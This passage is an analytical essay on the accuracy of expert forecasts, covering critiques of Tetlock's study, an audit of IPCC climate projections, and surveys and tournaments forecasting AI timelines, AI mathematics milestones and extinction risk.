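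The experts in Tetlock's study made their judgments alone, which Gardner and Tetlock called "hardly the ideal forecasting method". Tetlock did not compare them with panels using Delphi or structured analogies, so the study does not show whether those methods would have done better. Collins suspects that many experts answered off the top of their heads, since they were filling out a survey with little at stake. The study is a fair test of unaided judgment as people usually give it, but perhaps not of the best an expert could do with a week to think.

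### Were the questions too hard?

Bryan Caplan, an economist who greatly admires Tetlock's book, thinks it makes experts look worse than they are. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed to the book's methodological appendix, where Tetlock says he chose questions so as not to bother experts too often with "dumb questions". Those are the questions on which the experts in a field agree. Caplan concludes that, by leaving them out, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but showed little about the settled core of their subject.

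Caplan developed the argument in a 2007 essay for the journal *Critical Review*, which he summarised in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* on Bet On It. He wrote that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimps. An expert asked about next year's growth would never say a million per cent, but a chimp guessing freely might. Tetlock's three sensible ranges prevented the chimp from making such errors. Caplan also complained that Tetlock compared experts with laymen in only one major instance, the Berkeley students, and made too little of how badly the laymen did.

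Caplan is right that easier questions would have improved the experts' results relative to chance. If Tetlock had asked whether France and Germany would be at war within a year, every expert would have correctly said no. But a rule that predicts no change would also have been correct, so easy questions would have done little to help the experts against the extrapolation rules, which Collins regards as the proper baseline. Governments also rarely pay for advice on questions to which everyone knows the answer.

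*Critical Review* published a symposium on the book in 2010. In it, Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, found it odd that anyone was surprised by Tetlock's results. He argued that expertise is unusual knowledge of the facts about a subject and does not include a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions. He thus defended experts as sources of information but conceded most of what Armstrong said about them as forecasters.

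Tetlock had adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions. The adjustment helped foxes and hedgehogs alike, so the hedgehogs stayed behind. Difficulty therefore does not explain why hedgehogs did worse than foxes, but the adjustment does not answer Caplan's point about experts in general. Tetlock's later complaints about misuse of the book are similar to Caplan's. The British politician Michael Gove invoked it in 2016 against economists who warned about leaving the European Union. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading". In his introduction to the 2017 edition, which the New Statesman quotes, he complained that "know-nothings" had used the book as proof that knowledge is useless.

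Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that it is very hard for anyone to forecast events five years ahead appreciably better than random guessing, and that those who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation.

### The audit of the climate forecasts

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, predicted substantial warming over the rest of the century. Green and Armstrong asked 240 experts, most of them IPCC authors or reviewers, to name the most credible source of long-term temperature forecasts. Of the 42 who gave references, 30 chose the IPCC report.

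Green and Armstrong then audited the report's chapter on climate models against Armstrong's list of forecasting principles, which had grown to 140. After reading the chapter, each spent about an hour rating it from −2 to +2 on every principle. Their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35. They considered 127 principles relevant and found enough information to rate 89. They judged that the chapter violated 72 of these, 60 of them clearly.

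The close agreement is less impressive than it looks because both raters had helped develop the audit software. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published. The count also gives every principle the same weight, although Green and Armstrong say that only 31 of the 140 have strong empirical support. Some of the violations, such as failing to test the client's understanding of the methods, have no bearing on whether the temperature forecast is right, but others do. For example, Green and Armstrong reasonably looked for a comparison of how accurately the models and simple alternatives had forecast long-term temperatures in the past, and found none in the chapter.

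Green and Armstrong's argument depends most on how they classified climate models. They treat any expert forecast made without well-established forecasting principles as unaided, even one expressed in equations. They called climate models "mathematical ways for the experts to express their opinions", and argued that if the models contained only the laws of physics, they would all give the same output. Modellers do have to estimate some things, such as the behaviour of clouds. But because someone else can repeat every step of a computer model, it fits Armstrong's 2001 definition of a structured method better than most of the methods he recommends. None of the studies behind his low opinion of unaided judgment, from the 1980 review to the conflict experiments, tested anything like a physical model.

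They concluded from the audit that claims of future warming had "no more credence" than claims of cooling, and that a no-change forecast would be better than the IPCC's. They added that this did not mean the climate would stay the same, only that too little was known to make useful long-term forecasts.

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt had already replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. He wrote that Green and Armstrong did not seem to have come across modelling based on physics. They had marked the models down for not being tested on data outside the sample used to build them. According to Schmidt, modellers tune their models mainly to the present-day climate, not to the history of temperature changes, so that history is itself a test. The models had also been run on the last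 ice age, and modellers had forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before they occurred. He added that IPCC projections had already beaten a no-change forecast. Much of the post is mockery, including an audit of Green and Armstrong against six principles he made up for the purpose, but his points about testing answer the paper's main complaint.

Green and Armstrong's evidence on accuracy came mostly from short-range forecasts. Seasonal temperature forecasts in New Zealand were right 48% of the time, no better than chance, and a simple model beat 11 complex ones at predicting El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, over the next three months. Failure at that range is weak evidence that forecasts for several decades will fail. People in London, for example, know that July will be warmer than January even though they can't predict whether a day three weeks from now will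 be warmer than today.

### What follows from a flawed forecast, and what happened

If the audit was right on every point, the IPCC report gave little reason to expect warming, but that did not make warming unlikely. A forecast of no change also needed its own support. Even without the IPCC report, a forecaster in 2007 would have had three decades of rising temperatures to go on and a well-understood reason for the rise, the heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide. Armstrong and Green's later rule for dropping a trend applies when a series moves against the direction that experts expect, but temperatures were moving in the expected direction.

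Temperatures since then have been much closer to the IPCC's forecast than to the no-change forecast. The IPCC's 2007 report projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade over the next two decades. In NASA's surface temperature record, 2015 to 2024 was on average about 0.4°C warmer than 1998 to 2007. The midpoints of those periods are 17 years apart, so the IPCC's rate implied a rise of 0.34°C. No change looked like the better forecast for a while, since temperatures from 2008 to 2013 stayed close to their 2007 level, but every year from 2015 to 2024 was well above that level.

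Temperatures had been rising by a little under 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, and anyone who extended that trend would have done about as well as the IPCC, so the outcome does not show that complex climate models forecast better than simple rules. But a trend line cannot estimate how much less warming there would be if countries cut their emissions, and Green and Armstrong listed the effects of different policies among the things governments need forecasts of.

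## Expert surveys on AI timelines and risk

Many of the best-known forecasts of when AI will match people, and of how dangerous it might be, come from expert surveys. In Armstrong's terms, these surveys are partly unaided judgment, because the questioning and averaging are structured but each respondent usually answers without a method.

Some surveys add more structure to expert judgment than others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Its method comes close to averaging unaided judgments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. The institute's 2022 tournament added even more structure, with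 months of organised argument and rewards for accuracy.

### Armstrong's conditions applied to AI

Armstrong and his colleagues thought conditions favoured unaided judgment when the expert expects small changes, knows the situation well and gets good feedback. Forecasts of advanced AI fail the first condition because they concern machines overtaking people at nearly everything. AI progress also has many causes. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half the research effort, funding, training data, algorithmic progress or fall in computing costs. Respondents thought each of the five had mattered substantially.

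AI researchers know the systems and have watched them improve, though the median survey respondent had worked in their area for only five years. Investment and regulation will also affect when AI milestones are reached, and these researchers have no special knowledge of either.

How soon forecasters get feedback depends on how far ahead they look. Developers publish new test scores every few months, so people who predict next year's scores can soon check their accuracy, while those who make forecasts for the 2040s must wait decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. By Armstrong's standards, a researcher's guess about next year's test scores may be worth something, but the same researcher's date for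 human-level AI is close to the worst case for expert judgment.

### 2047 or 2116

In a fall 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The median respondent's own date may differ from 2047, though people often call that year the median forecast.

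The same calculation had given 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The date moved one year earlier in six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so a one-year shift is not trivial, but it is proportionally smaller than 13 years out of 38. Respondents seem to have revised their general sense of where AI was heading more than their view of particular abilities.

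Expert timelines have also lengthened. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to people who had answered in 2016. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, shortly before progress sped up.

Grace and colleagues also asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. These respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2116, compared with 2164 in the previous survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. The researchers can't fully explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Those asked about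 occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, although the instructions said to consider feasibility, not adoption.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The 13-year shift between surveys is probably real, since both surveys used both versions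 and even the later of the two new dates was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. But the 17-year gap between the two versions was larger than that shift, which followed the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

There should be a newer survey than the 2023 one. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question, AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It had appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered it.

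### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on answers from April and May, gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These look like the same forecast as Grace's, but the milestone is different. The institute asked about a commercially available system that does two things:

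- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This target excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person, so in those respects it is easier to meet than Grace's.

The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, also assume that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. Without the assumption, the experts' chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their conditional 75% point is 2065, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by then, so their even-odds year is probably in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies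 medians from separate answers, but it is more useful to a reader than the conditional date of 2050.

Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting each other's opinions. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already changed its description of an earlier question after critics pointed out that a forecast of what panelists will say about AI progress is not a probability of the progress itself.

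The useful evidence on how expectations have changed comes from asking the same people the same question twice. People who answered the panel's question about AI's overall impact in both 2025 and 2026 had raised their expectations. The headline dates suggest that experts became slightly more cautious between 2023 and 2026, but comparing them across surveys is nearly worthless because the milestones and respondents differ.

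Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a suspicion that experts always put human-level AI about 25 years away. Their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, had an overall median of 2040, some 27 years ahead. The 2023 estimate of 2047 and the 2026 estimate of 2050 were both 24 years ahead. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys don't fit the pattern, with gaps of 45 and 38 years.

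### The tournament forecasts that have come due

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides the best check on accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages of deliberation. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

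Four of the outcomes concerned how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
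| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, were further off. The experts may have come closer because they were more optimistic about their own subject, rather than because they knew more about AI. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in their field, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The four AI results are also not independent, because they all reflect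 the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

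This result is evidence against the view that structure fixes the problems of unaided judgment. The participants had months to think, people to argue with and a reason to be accurate, but they still badly underestimated AI progress. The tournament had no comparison group answering alone and unpaid, so deliberation may have helped somewhat. Even so, nearly all the participants made a large error in the same direction, which averaging their forecasts can't remove.

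### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert answers of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts answered 30% or lower and a quarter answered 81% or higher. Some of the doubters pointed to the rules of the prize, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

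On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program, and two organisations that work on such software endorsed it the next day.

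The panel's question is still open. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that "solved" means the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. For "substantially assist", five specialists would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have been made without AI. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Institute accepted that Alpöge had a formally verified proof, but it expects the work of understanding the proof to be "arduous".

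The fine print makes the forecasts hard to judge. Mayland gave 2027 only a 2% chance, because a solution would have had to appear in print by the end of 2025. Someone who fully expected a proof in 2026 could have given the same figure, so it isn't evidence of underestimating AI. The figure for 2030 may prove very good or very bad, depending on how quickly mathematicians digest 17 million lines of code. The figure for 2040 is more informative because it leaves plenty of time for the formalities. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would still have no recognised share in solving any of the seven problems by then. If recognition does come by 2040, a 60% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.32, which is better than the 0.5 for a 50% forecast and respectable given that most of the experts did not expect the proof so soon.

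Grace's survey is a better test because it asked about feasibility and did not involve the Clay Institute. In 2023, its respondents estimated that AI was 27 years from solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The proof came three years later. A person steered the search, so the machine did not quite solve the problem unaided, but the 27-year estimate now looks far too long.

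### What the errors say about dates

Even if experts forecast so poorly that their dates for human-level AI mean nothing, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is a long way off. An unreliable forecast could be much too early or much too late. Similarly, the flaws Green and Armstrong found in the climate forecasts did not make warming unlikely. Recent errors about AI's abilities tend to be underestimates. The tournament participants underestimated progress on all four tests, and Grace's respondents did so on mathematics. The 2026 panel may also be underestimating progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours before it closed.

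These errors don't justify subtracting a fixed number of years from 2047 or 2050, because a test score or a proof is much narrower than every task in every office. Earlier forecasts also erred by being too early. Müller and Bostrom recall that AI's founders soon promised human-level machines within a few decades. Still, anyone who uses weak expert accuracy to argue for *later* dates has to explain why experts' forecasts would now be too early when their recent ones were too late.

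Short-range accuracy has not been much of a guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. In the tournament, the correlations between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

### Forecasts of extinction

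Grace and colleagues also asked about the worst outcomes. Some respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen *because people were unable to control AI systems*. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The averages, 16.2% and 19.4%, are also in the wrong order, as they were in 2022. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when he split Canada's future into detailed scenarios, and here too a vivid cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

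The effects can be much larger among non-specialists. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates probably wouldn't vary that much, but nobody knows how much they would vary.

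Nobody can correct such forecasts by scoring them against outcomes either. People could score a forecast of extinction within a century only if humanity survived, and only after the hundred years had passed.

The case for using expert surveys despite these problems is strongest for questions about the next few years. Researchers sometimes know of a new method that is about to break a trend, which extrapolating from past test scores would miss. Their written reasons can be more useful than their numbers, as with the panelists who had read the prize rules. The median also beat most individuals in the tournament, so a survey is a better source than whichever expert is in the news. For near-term questions, it makes sense to start from the trend, then look at what the panel and the best tournament forecasters expect and their reasons for departing from it.

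The case for treating surveys only as a record of opinion is stronger for dates decades away, and strongest for extinction. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and no track record shows which wording produces more accurate answers. Surveys can still test claims about what researchers believe, though not the danger itself. Between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer, so the share in the whole field could be lower. But the figure does refute the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously.
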